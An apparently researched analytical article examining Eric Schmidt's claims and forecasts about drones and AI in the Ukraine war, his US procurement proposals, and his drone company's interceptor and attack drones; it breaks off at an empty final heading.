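# Eric Schmidt on AI, drones and the future of warfare after Ukraine

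## Eric Schmidt and the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and now campaigns for Western armies to rebuild themselves around cheap drones and artificial intelligence. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president until 2021, and then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank focused on technological rivalry with China. His involvement with Ukraine began in September 2022, about seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion, when he spent 36 hours in Kyiv at the invitation of the Yalta European Strategy forum, according to The Star's *Ex-Google CEO says Ukraine proves value of IT in war* (2022). He has made regular trips since, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), which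 he co-wrote. He has also become a manufacturer, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) counts his company Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, among the key players in bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. He therefore comments on the war with both unusual access to commanders and a commercial interest.

### The weapons

The most important weapon in Schmidt's account is the FPV ("first-person-view") drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using a camera feed shown in goggles, usually straight into the target. In mid-2023 he put its price at around $400 and its payload at up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. FPV pilots rarely find their own targets. Surveillance drones do that from much higher up, and some can stay aloft for twelve hours. Their crews pass the location to an FPV pilot or to the crew of a bomber drone, which drops its munitions and flies home. Russia paired the Orlan-10 surveillance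 drone with the Lancet, an attack drone larger than an FPV, in one of its most effective combinations.

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, long-range attack drones designed in Iran that Russia now builds itself. According to the Oman Observer, it launched more than 6,200 in July 2025, fourteen times as many as in July 2024, including 728 on a single day. The air-defence missiles fired at Shaheds cost far more than the drones do, so Ukrainian companies developed interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. On the best nights in mid-2025, AI-guided interceptors brought down 60 to 70 per cent of their targets.

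Jamming means drowning out or faking the satellite signal that tells a drone where it is, or the radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. An FPV drone can fly without satellite navigation because its pilot can see where it is going, but if the radio link fails, the pilot can no longer see or steer. Engineers on both sides have tried several solutions. Some radios hop rapidly between frequencies. Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a hair-thin glass cable that unspools behind them. The cable cannot be jammed, but it adds weight and can snag or break. Terminal guidance software steers the drone through the last part of its attack, after a target has been chosen, so the drone can still hit the target if the link is lost in the final seconds.

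### Who was ahead

Schmidt returned from his first trip to Ukraine optimistic. Ukrainian troops retook about 2,500 square kilometres while he was there, and his trip report, *The First Networked War* (Schmidt, 2022), emphasised the contribution of software. Ukraine had 20,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The government had moved its records to the cloud within weeks. Officials had added menus to Diia, the app Ukrainians use for passports and taxes, so that citizens could report Russian targets with photographs. By December, Schmidt (2022) was writing on the opinion site Project Syndicate that Ukraine was "now winning the world's first digitally networked war".

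Schmidt gave the fullest version of this view in early 2023, in *Innovation Power*. He attributed Ukraine's survival partly to Ukrainian resolve, Russian weakness and Western support, and much of the rest to technology. He defined "innovation power" as a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies, and wrote that Ukraine had been "nimbler" at this than Russia. The events of 2022 fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with one in which Russian blunders were the main cause. Schmidt himself later said that the Russians were quite incompetent at the start of the war.

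After his next visit, Schmidt published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2023. In the extended version, *The Future of War Seen on the Battlefields of Ukraine*, he conceded that he had been "completely wrong" about which drones would matter. Based on the American experience, he had first expected expensive aircraft for both surveillance and precision strikes, and later simple surveillance drones working with bombers. Ukrainian units instead wanted FPV drones, which came out of a racing hobby. He also reported that Russia was firing 50,000 artillery rounds a day, roughly ten times the Ukrainian rate, and flying more surveillance and one-way attack drones than Ukraine. One recent estimate put Ukrainian losses at 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month. Schmidt wrote that the two sides were more finely balanced than he had expected.

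That autumn Schmidt still emphasised speed. Schmidt and Roper (2023), writing in *Time* after a visit to a front-line unit, described warfare that "transforms at startup speeds". By January 2024 he had concluded that speed no longer favoured Ukraine and that Russia had "caught up in the innovation contest". He supported this in *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War* with details from a trip the month before. Russian forces had copied the coordinated attacks that Ukraine had pioneered the previous summer. They surveyed the ground from above, struck the first targets with FPVs, and only then sent vehicles through the minefields. Ukraine had nothing to match Russia's Orlan and Lancet drones working together. Ukrainian officials estimated that Russia could make or buy about 100,000 drones a month, twice what Ukraine could produce.

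For a while after that, Schmidt wrote more about the United States than about Ukraine. In August 2024 he and Mark Milley, the retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was unready for this kind of war. They then made the case to a wider audience in Kelly (2024), *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future*. In a May 2025 interview, published as the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, Schmidt divided the war into an opening for which Ukraine was unprepared, a period in which Ukraine grew stronger in drones while Russia sorted out its tactics, and a period in which Russia pushed Ukraine back. He said the two sides were now much more balanced and that "Russia is not winning and Ukraine is not losing." He admitted that, like most people, he had underestimated Russia's ability to get organized, and said that, as a rule of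 thumb, Russian forces adopted a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks.

American, European and Ukrainian officials gave a similar assessment that month, telling the *Washington Post* that Russia's advantage was declining (Fenbert, 2025, *Russia losing battlefield edge in war against Ukraine, WP reports*). But Ukraine then lost ground relatively quickly from May to August 2025, according to weekly data compiled by Texty.org.ua (2026) in *Is Russia winning ground, or just paying more for it?*. Over the whole of 2025, Russia took less than one per cent of Ukraine's territory.

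That last figure comes from Schmidt's February 2026 column in the *Financial Times*, which the Belarusian news site Charter 97 summarised in *Ex-Google Head Voices Future Forecasts After Visit To Ukraine*. The column was gloomier than his Milken remarks because Schmidt could see no level of losses at which Russia would admit defeat. Ukrainian officials estimated that 30,000 to 35,000 Russian soldiers were being killed or wounded every month, and a Russian infiltrating the front on foot or by motorcycle had about a one-in-three chance of being killed by a drone, yet the attacks continued. If Schmidt is right, Ukraine cannot count on attrition to end the war.

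In November, *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, an independent assessment by Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, put Russian casualties above 35,000 a month and found that Russia was losing more men than it recruited. Its forces were on course to shrink for the first year since 2022. Schmidt still looks right about what the Kremlin would tolerate, since the attacks had not stopped. But attrition can also work without changing anyone's mind in Moscow, if the army runs short of soldiers.

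Outside observers grew more optimistic about Ukraine in the spring and early summer of 2026. Engelsberg Ideas' *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* (2026), published in May, argued that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. In June, experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Has the Tide Turned Against Russia in the Ukraine War?* (2026) thought that Ukrainian gains and strikes on Russian supply lines were eroding Moscow's advantage. But in a *Washington Post* column in September, Schmidt wrote that he had left Ukraine more worried than at any time since the first days of the invasion. The Greek defence journalist Golovan (2026) set out Schmidt's reasons in *Πρώην CEO της Google*. Russia had always had the larger industry and population, and now it was adapting technically too. When Ukraine fielded interceptor drones against the Shaheds, Russia responded with faster, jet-powered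 versions that are much harder to shoot down. It was also developing a satellite network to rival Starlink. Meanwhile, one Ukrainian commander told Schmidt that his unit had stopped looking for new targets because it had already found more than it had drones to hit.

He repeated the warning in October in an interview with *The Economist*, which survives in a translation by the Russian state outlet InoSMI, *"Рассвет" меняет правила игры* (2026), that inserted hostile headlines between his answers. He said it had always seemed that Ukraine was better at modernising and that Russia was slow and clumsy. This is an odd recollection, because Schmidt had written in January 2024 that Russia had caught up, and in May 2025 he had described it copying Ukrainian ideas within weeks. His accounts did change by the autumn of 2026, but more narrowly, from a Russia that mostly imitated to one that also devised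 its own answers, such as the jet Shaheds and a "mesh" network in which drones relay signals to one another, so that a pilot can control an aircraft far beyond the range of his own radio.

The September column is also odd because Schmidt grew more alarmed while Russia was stuck. Until then, his verdicts had broadly followed the front. He was hopeful during Ukraine's advance in 2022, bleak after its failed offensive in 2023, and balanced when neither side seemed to be gaining. The Texty figures show the Russian advance stalling between June and September 2026 as losses climbed, and Legalov's Radio Svoboda report, *Россия развивается*, directly contrasted the column with news of Ukrainian advances.

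Watling's assessment helps reconcile the two, because he judges the front and the rear separately. In his view, Ukraine is gaining the advantage at the front, where it has made small, successful counterattacks, while Russia is ahead in the long-range campaign against cities and power stations. Russia's jet-powered weapons cruise too high for Ukraine's cheap interceptors to catch. He also confirms that mesh networks are beginning to let Russian crews hit moving vehicles well behind the lines, although he considers Ukraine much better coordinated at such attacks. This largely supports Schmidt's specific observations about Russian technology. Schmidt's general alarm is justified for the air war over Ukrainian cities, but less so for the front. Even so, Ukraine is unlikely to break through there. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) described Ukraine's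 most successful recent offensive as months of gradual advances by small assault groups, for a gain of 10 to 15 kilometres.

### His forecasts

Schmidt has predicted the direction of drone warfare better than its timing. His clearest success came in January 2024, when he wrote that both armies would turn to destroying each other's drones and that the fighting would become drone against drone. Eighteen months later interceptors were attacking Shaheds nightly, and by late 2026 Watling listed Russian interceptors among the threats to Ukraine's strike drones. Schmidt's July 2023 prediction that naval drones were "next" also came true. By that November Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 15 Russian naval vessels and damaged 12, largely with drones. That prediction was fairly safe, since his trip report from September 2022 already mentioned Ukrainian work on strikes "above and below water".

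Schmidt's early view of jamming soon turned out to be wrong. In July 2023 he wrote that the new FPV drones had largely proved unjammable, thanks in part to frequency-hopping radios. Six months later he reported that Russia's superior electronic warfare let it jam and fake the signals between Ukrainian drones and their pilots. By the time of his February 2026 column, a Russian unit, Rubicon, was spreading the use of fibre-optic drones, which are cumbersome and worth using only because radio links are vulnerable.

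He made a related mistake about autonomy. He had advised Ukrainian developers to build drones that could find and hit a target using AI, but he told the Milken audience that this had turned out not to be enough. Targets move while the drone is on its way, the software's aim is imperfect, and people want to see what they are hitting. Ukraine also runs a points scheme that rewards proven kills, so they have to be recorded on video. All of this makes the radio link more important, and it should have made him cautious about predicting further automation. But in the same conversation he predicted that the connection between surveillance drones and the bomber drones that act on what they see would be automated before the end of 2025.

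In February 2026 Schmidt was still describing automated targeting and swarms (many drones coordinated by software so that one person can direct them all) as the next phase, for which Ukraine had now built the radars, surveillance drones and data systems. He called automation an urgent priority. In an interview later that year, reported in Gardels's *AI & Drones*, he again said that the shift from piloting drones to supervising them was still to come.

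In January 2024 Schmidt expected longer-ranged drones to let their operators stay hundreds of miles from the battlefield. This has happened for some long-range aircraft, but ordinary front-line pilots are still close enough to be hunted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that drones under live FPV control were flying at distances once associated with strategic weapons. This became known in February 2026, when Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of Starlink on these drones. Schmidt told Gardels that Ukrainians prize killing a Russian drone operator above destroying a tank.

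It is too early to judge two of his warnings. In February he reported that Russia meant to raise its use of Shaheds to more than 1,000 a day during 2026, about five times the daily average of July 2025. In October he said Russia's satellite network, Rassvet ("Dawn"), would be ready in about a year, around autumn 2027, and that nobody would then be able to block it and Russian crews could hunt for targets anywhere in Ukraine. His claim about blocking deserves some suspicion, given what he wrote about FPV radios in 2023.

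## The case that cheap drones have changed combat

Schmidt thinks the war in Ukraine has revealed a general change in warfare, and that American forces are badly equipped for it. His argument has four premises. Cheap weapons have become accurate. Constant surveillance exposes anything that moves. A technical advantage lasts only a few weeks, so adapting quickly matters. The side that builds the most drones will probably win.

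Schmidt uses "precision mass" to mean very large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. He told Gardels in *AI & Drones* that armies used to choose between firing a lot of artillery inaccurately and firing a few expensive guided weapons accurately. With cheap drones, satellite navigation and sensors, they no longer have to choose. He also thinks precision mass is more humane, because a $500 drone that flies through a single window does far less harm than artillery that flattens the block. Davis (2025) made a similar case in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, arguing that cheap drones undermine the old principle of concentrating forces, and expected their production to accelerate.

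Schmidt bases the premise about surveillance largely on what he saw in Ukraine. According to *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, his August 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, about 3,000 Ukrainian troops fly reconnaissance drones around the clock along a 750-mile front, and a brigade command centre may show 60 video feeds at once. On one visit he watched drone crews spot a lone Russian van five miles from the front and destroy it. The essay calls this a "transparent battlefield". Soldiers near the front move mostly at sunrise and sunset, when neither daylight nor infrared cameras work well.

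Tanks have become scarce as a result. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian surveillance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. But surveillance doesn't detect everything. Russian infantry still get across in groups of two to five, hidden under thermal sheeting, and both armies prefer to attack in bad weather, when drones fly and detect targets poorly.

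Schmidt says the most dangerous weapon keeps changing, from the Lancet in 2023 to the FPV drone in 2024 and the fibre-optic drone in 2025. Ukrainian teams test new radios and antennas near the front and update their software almost daily. But Schmidt also says Russia copies Ukrainian inventions within six weeks. If so, fast adaptation mostly stops a side from falling behind and can't keep it ahead for long, which makes numbers more important.

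Schmidt therefore calls this a "war of factories", like the Second World War. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, and Russia's output of Shaheds rose from 300 a month to 5,000 in about a year. Schmidt put Ukraine's 2025 target at 10 million when he spoke to the Milken Institute audience in May, but at a little over four million in August. Production totals also include drones that never fly. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that a quarter of FPVs had faults that prevented take-off.

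### What Schmidt and Milley want to change

Milley and Schmidt (2024), in *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future*, concluded that the United States buys the wrong weapons, too slowly. They proposed replacing ten-year procurement cycles with shorter contracts, because the long cycles can tie the Pentagon to a system long after it is outdated. They also wanted more suppliers. Five large companies received over 30 per cent of Defense Department contract money in 2022, and venture-backed companies won less than one per cent of contracts in 2023. Milley and Schmidt thought the shares should be "far more equal", and disclosed that Schmidt was a longtime investor in defence technology. They also proposed more independent small, mobile units, modelled on special forces, which could keep fighting if an enemy cut their link to headquarters.

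Schmidt is blunter on his own. In October 2024 he suggested that the United States give away its thousands of stored tanks and "buy a drone instead", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ex-Google top manager calls on US army to swap tanks for drones* (2024). At the Milken Institute he said a new American weapon typically takes about 16 years, although the stages he listed add up to only 10 to 12 years. Either is far too long if weapons go out of date in weeks. He told Kelly that the solution is to develop weapons in small steps, as technology companies develop software, without fixing the whole design at the start.

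### Where the casualty figures come from

In his Foreign Affairs essay, Schmidt attributed 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80 per cent of Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones, without naming a source. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drones in Modern Warfare* also attributes about 80 per cent of casualties to drones, but only 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, a broader category than armour. Jajcay thought a commonly repeated figure of 60 to 70 per cent of casualties was probably about right.

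In 2026 Schmidt told Gardels that Ukrainian drone units had caused 96 per cent of Russian casualties that March. The figure traces to the monthly tally that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced on 3 April, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia’s losses in March* (2026). *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, attributes 33,988 Russians killed or seriously wounded to drones and 1,363 to artillery, which makes the drones' share 96.1 per cent.

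However, these are only the hits that units filmed for Ukraine's points scheme. Drones carry their own cameras, but a mortar crew needs a drone to film its hits, and mines and rifle fire usually leave no footage. The published breakdown lists only drones and artillery. It may also give drones credit for other weapons' work, because an FPV that kills a soldier already wounded by a mortar presumably gets the points. Jajcay found that most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit.

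The number of unfilmed casualties is hard to estimate. Daily figures from Ukraine's General Staff pointed to just over 32,000 Russian casualties in March, according to razomua.media's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* (2026). That is fewer than the 35,351 in the video count, so we can't calculate unfilmed casualties by subtracting the video count from the General Staff's total.

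Drones probably cause most Russian casualties. Even Jajcay, who is not enthusiastic about drones, accepts that. But Schmidt presented a share of filmed hits as a share of all casualties, and the true figure is probably lower.

### What a hit costs

Schmidt told Gardels that armies can now field huge numbers of weapons that "each hit exactly what they aim at". But in his 2025 essay, he puts the average unit's success rate with FPV drones at no more than ten per cent and the price of each drone at under $800. At $800 a drone and one hit in ten, each hit costs $8,000 in drones.

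Jajcay's team did better. It hit the intended target on 43 per cent of sorties, at about $500 a sortie, or roughly $1,200 a hit. (The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if missions the team declined to fly are included, but those used up no drones.) Russian jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of sorties. These figures come from only one team, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* warns that people readily turn real but partial experience of a weapon into a general truth, a warning that applies to Jajcay as much as to Schmidt.

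Finding the targets costs extra. One brigade in Schmidt's essay spends about $2.5 million a month on surveillance drones, and brigades on the busiest fronts use more than 5,000 FPVs a month. If a brigade spent that much on surveillance, used 5,000 FPVs and hit with one in ten, it would get 500 hits a month. Surveillance would add $5,000 to the cost of each hit, for a total of $13,000. This estimate assigns slightly too much of the surveillance cost to FPVs, because bomber drones and artillery use the same surveillance, but it leaves out the pilots' pay and training.

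Schmidt likes to say that a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank, a ratio of a thousand to one. He and Milley gave a more careful version, in which ten $500 drones immobilise a $10 million tank. Neither comparison allows for many misses or for good armour. Watling reports that suitably modified armoured vehicles can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable. One Ukrainian platoon had kept four captured Russian tanks running for over a year, although they took between two and twelve hits per operation. If it took 16 hits at $13,000 each to destroy a $5 million tank, the attackers would have spent $208,000. The tank would still have cost 24 times as much, so Schmidt's basic point holds, but with a much smaller ratio.

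A commander also needs to know whether another weapon could hit the same target for less. Schmidt wrote in 2023 that kamikaze drones were "cheaper than a mortar round", but Jajcay puts a mortar shell at under $100. Mortars miss too, but even ten shells would cost less than $1,000. Jajcay adds that a good mortar crew can hit a target in less than five minutes, while his team needed about fifteen. He also says he could not remember striking anything beyond mortar range. FPVs are worth the extra cost against a moving vehicle or a soldier inside a building, but Jajcay says fewer than a tenth of his team's missions were successful strikes that only an FPV could have carried out.

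### Shaheds and Patriots

Schmidt makes a similar comparison for air defence. Russia aims to produce 1,000 Shaheds a day, he told Gardels, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptor missiles in the previous year. At that rate, Russia would make about 600 drones for every missile. But he is comparing a Russian target with actual American output. At the 5,000 Shaheds a month he reported in 2025, the ratio would be 100 to one.

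Patriots are also the wrong thing to count, because Ukraine needs them mainly for ballistic missiles, as Schmidt himself explained at the Milken Institute, and increasingly uses interceptor drones against Shaheds. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its forces intercepted 33,686 Russian drones in March 2026, more than a thousand a day. Many were probably much smaller than Shaheds, but Patriots can't have shot down more than a tiny fraction of them.

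The cost comparison applies better to countries without cheap interceptors. Schmidt says that Iran's cheap drones forced the United States and the Gulf states to defend themselves with expensive missile systems. In an earlier example, he and Milley said that Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, while the interceptions cost more than $2 billion.

Schmidt also argues that a very good defence can still fail. If the defenders of the Strait of Hormuz stopped 97 per cent of Iranian drones and missiles, he says, the other three per cent could still sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, after which insurance premiums would rise and ships would go elsewhere. Ukraine intercepted 89.9 per cent of Russian missiles and drones in March 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia lost over 35,000 soldiers in March* (2026), so about 10 per cent got through, more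 than three times the share in Schmidt's example. Ukraine has suffered terribly from these attacks, but it is still fighting. A country at war can tolerate a much higher share getting through than a shipping lane can, because shipowners can leave.

An imperfect defence also makes attacks expensive. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones against a well-defended Russian site, about ten reach it, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives, which could be well worth it to hit a large oil refinery but not a truck.

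### Tanks and artillery

Schmidt's 2025 essay claims that drones have "largely supplanted" tanks, mortars and even artillery. But it also describes Ukrainian gunners pinning down Russian infantry so that bomber drones can reach a target, and shelling Russian drone pilots' positions.

Watling argues that drones work best alongside older weapons. He describes how some of Ukraine's best units capture a position over five to ten days. Drones find the defenders' guns and supply routes, mine the roads behind them, and strike their fighting positions. When the assault begins, the attackers jam heavily to protect themselves, which also interferes with their own FPVs, so unguided artillery becomes much more useful. Tanks and armoured carriers then bring up the infantry and draw fire away from them. Ukrainian officers estimated losses in successful attacks of this kind at 5 to 10 per cent, compared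 with up to 50 per cent in failed assaults that don't use these methods, though the figures come from only two commanders. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, one of its analysts also credited Ukraine's recent improvement more to the integration of drones, infantry and artillery than to drones themselves.

Schmidt has partly answered this objection. He told Gardels that the right unit of analysis is the whole system that lets an army see, decide, communicate and strike, rather than the individual drone. That is closer to Watling's view than "buy a drone instead" is. But he still sees little use for tanks, and told the Milken audience that the United States doesn't need the ones it has in storage.

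Copying Ukraine's army is also risky. Schmidt acknowledges that Ukraine turned to drones largely because it lacked conventional weapons and soldiers. American forces have more options. Bay (2024), in *On Point*, replied to Milley and Schmidt that the United States can destroy enemy air defences, which neither Russia nor Ukraine can do, and that microwave weapons and other counters to drones were on the way. Watling doubts that NATO should adopt methods Ukraine developed for holding a long front with weakened units.

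### Attack and defence

Schmidt has been inconsistent about whether drones help the attacker or the defender. In 2023 he and Will Roper, a former US Air Force official, predicted in TIME that large numbers of cheap weapons would dominate offence while defence became "increasingly unaffordable". In 2024 he and Milley wrote that cheap drones make offence much easier. But by 2025 he was describing a front where neither army could gather its forces for an attack, and in 2026 he compared future front lines to the no-man's-land of the First World War.

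Both views can be right, because "offence" can mean destroying things or taking ground. Drones make it cheap to hit a tanker, a refinery or a parked aircraft, and expensive to protect one. But soldiers and vehicles have to cross open country to take ground, and the defender's drones can hit them there just as cheaply. The 2023 prediction fits long-range bombardment but not the land war in Ukraine.

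Ukraine has built its defences around drones. Schmidt's 2025 essay describes a planned "drone line", a corridor six or seven miles wide with ditches, mines, razor wire and hundreds of drone teams. Watling describes a "wall of drones" that wears down Russian forces across a belt of about 30 kilometres. Charter97 reported that Schmidt used a similar phrase, "drone wall", in his February 2026 column when discussing the tense peace that might follow the war.

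Wilde (2024) warned that overestimating drones and AI could entrench the stalemate Ukraine needed to break. Watling's evidence partly supports this warning. Ukraine relied on drones to make up for a shortage of recruits, and its thin lines let Russian infantry slip through. Its dependence on fewer kinds of weapon also made its forces easier for Russia to counter.

Drones can still help an attacker by cutting the defenders' supplies. Russian strikes on Ukrainian vehicles and supply routes enabled rapid advances near Pokrovsk in the summer of 2025, according to ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* gives drones much of the credit for Ukraine retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026. Restrictions on Russia's use of Starlink that month may also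 have helped. Neither success led to a breakthrough, and neither side can concentrate enough force for one, according to Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026).

Schmidt's answer, in his February column, is for the side that wins the battle in the air to advance with unmanned ground and sea vehicles, which would take the first fire before any people followed. Ukraine has begun to use robots this way. By mid-2026 its ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month, and units were increasingly using armed ones to take and hold ground, according to the Hoover Institution. A typical robot costs about $24,000, so a brigade could buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle.

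*Ghost in the Machine*, a historical essay on unmanned war, argues that machines will probably make wars easier to start and harder to finish, and that an existential war will still need large numbers of soldiers. Schmidt shares some of this concern. He told Kelly he worried that the technology would "lower the cost of war", but said someone would invent it anyway and he would rather it happened on American terms. That may be a good reason to build the robots, but it doesn't address how many soldiers an army would need behind them.

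### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea, and Milley and Schmidt accept that it would need different weapons from those used in Ukraine. They want underwater drones, autonomous sea mines, and aerial drones that can stay up much longer. At the Milken Institute, Schmidt proposed placing drone boats in advance to stop Chinese transport ships during the roughly 100-mile crossing. He thought these would be more useful than aircraft carriers, which satellites can now find and hypersonic missiles can sink.

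These weapons would lose some of the advantages that drones have in Ukraine. Longer range usually costs more, and Watling notes that a heavier charge makes a drone both more expensive and easier to intercept. Rapid adaptation would also matter less. Milley and Schmidt expect that Taiwan and its allies would have to hit an enormous number of landing craft in a very short time, so the defenders would fight mostly with what they had already stockpiled.

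This strengthens Schmidt's complaint about slow procurement. He recalled a general telling him not to worry, because in a real war "all the rules go away" and he could get anything he wanted. Ukraine has had more than four years of war to build its drone industry, but Taiwan might have only days.

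## Schmidt's drone companies and his financial interest

Schmidt's company would be among the first to gain if the Pentagon bought weapons the way he recommends. He founded it in 2023, and it now supplies AI-guided drones to Ukraine, the United States and other NATO members. He said very little about it in public for its first two years, and most of what outsiders knew came from journalists.

### From Swift Beat to Perennial Autonomy

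Delaware records show that Swift Beat Holdings changed its name to White Stork Group, after Ukraine's national bird, in September 2023. An Estonian holding company, Volya Robotics, listed Schmidt as its sole beneficial owner. Forbes reported these filings in January 2024, in an article that UAS Vision reprinted as *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*. The article described a mass-producible drone that would use AI to find targets visually and keep working when its signals were jammed, but it named no source for this description.

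A second Forbes article that year, reprinted as UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, relied more on unnamed sources. Three said the company had renamed itself Project Eagle, and someone had registered a matching web domain in February. Two said Schmidt's team was testing prototypes with Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Others said it had hired at least a dozen people from Apple, SpaceX, Google and elsewhere. Schmidt declined to comment.

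Schmidt and several governments have since confirmed the main points. He called himself "a licensed arms dealer" in a 2024 talk at Stanford, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). In July 2025 the Ukrainian president's office named him as chief executive of Swift Beat. A NATO official confirmed in November 2025 that he had founded Project Eagle, and in March 2026 the US Army identified Perennial Autonomy as the same company under a new name (Rozouvan, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, 2026). Schmidt was still using the name "Swift Beat" more than a year after the change to Project Eagle.

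Schmidt originally planned to build attack drones. Ukrainian officials told him that they more urgently needed something to stop Shaheds, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* (2026). The company ended up making both.

### The three drones

Merops is the interceptor, a small propeller-driven aircraft that soldiers launch from a truck. It flies at up to 280 kilometres per hour, has a range of 5 to 20 kilometres and carries a two-kilogram fragmentation warhead, according to Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026). It can track a target by its radio signals, by its heat or with radar, and software steers it through the final approach. Each costs about $15,000, and officials think mass production could bring that below $10,000. They put the price of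 a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000, so even if half the interceptors missed, the defender would spend no more than the attacker.

According to *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), an official Pentagon notice, American service members decide whether to use lethal force with all three of the company's drones. But at a demonstration in November 2025, Merops located and engaged its targets autonomously. With this drone, the human decision may amount to authorising the launch.

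The Hornet is a fixed-wing attack drone for targets well behind the front, such as supply convoys. It has a polystyrene body and a two-metre wingspan, takes off from a catapult, and costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Other estimates are closer to $5,000. Sources agree on a payload of about five kilograms but not on the range. An unnamed source quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics* said it was up to 100 kilometres. A company pamphlet from early 2025 advertised more than 145 kilometres, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon*, gave 200 kilometres. The design may have improved over that time. A pilot flies the Hornet using two cameras, and its software can recognise targets and guide the last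 part of the attack.

Bumblebee is a quadcopter for attack and reconnaissance. Its software draws green squares around possible targets, including soldiers and vehicles, on the pilot's screen, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot picks one and hands over control, and the drone makes the final approach by itself. In 2025 a Ukrainian crew attacked a warehouse near the Russian border with a Bumblebee after jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The Bumblebee lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building, although the crew couldn't tell whether they had harmed anyone inside.

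Crews can also fly Bumblebees over the internet from hundreds of miles away and use them to carry radio relays or drop small mines. The newer version weighs less than nine kilograms. In July 2026, an American officer declined to give its price because negotiations were still under way.

### How well they work

The best-known claim about Schmidt's drones comes from a 2025 report, which credited them with about 90 per cent of the Shaheds shot down by drones. Their share of all Shaheds shot down is smaller, because Ukraine also uses missiles and guns. For example, if drones made 20 of every 100 kills, Schmidt's would have made about 18.

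By mid-2026 Merops had brought down more than 4,000 Russian drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Russia launched more Shaheds than that in July 2025 alone, so Merops has probably destroyed only a small fraction of those launched since it entered combat in June 2024. Its share of drone kills may also have fallen. TWZ's *Cheap interceptor drones proven in Ukraine protected U.S. troops against Iranian Shaheds* notes that Ukraine also has several locally made interceptors.

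Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told the New York Times that Merops had a hit rate "as high as 95 percent". That figure sounds like a best result rather than an average. Fedorov was also praising a supplier his government wanted more from. AI-guided interceptors as a group did considerably worse, even on their best nights in mid-2025.

The company advertised a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for Bumblebee when the software guided the final attack. Jajcay's team hit 43 per cent of the time with ordinary FPV drones. But the company's figure may leave out drones that crashed or were jammed before the software took over, whereas Jajcay counted every sortie.

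People who have handled Bumblebees generally rate them highly. Serhii, a pilot and technical consultant in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, said he had tested 15 drones with this kind of guidance and Bumblebee was the best. He said the first ones needed a professional pilot, but after several rounds of updates a beginner could fly them. They still had no night cameras. A Russian analyst, Aleksandr Lyubimov, wrote in 2025 that there was no effective countermeasure, but he thought the drone was poorly weatherproofed and had many "childhood flaws". He had no reason to flatter Schmidt, though he may have wanted to alarm Russian commanders.

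The most useful independent evidence comes from an American test at Fort Benning, Georgia, in July 2026. Soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment used an improved Bumblebee to ram small drones in the air, which the first version could do only to a limited extent. A reporter watched it bring down several, according to Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026). In a few cases it missed before succeeding, and once it lost a target it had locked on to. The software had difficulty detecting drones against trees. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, who was helping to assess the system, saw marked improvement but said it was "definitely not there yet".

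### The promise to Ukraine

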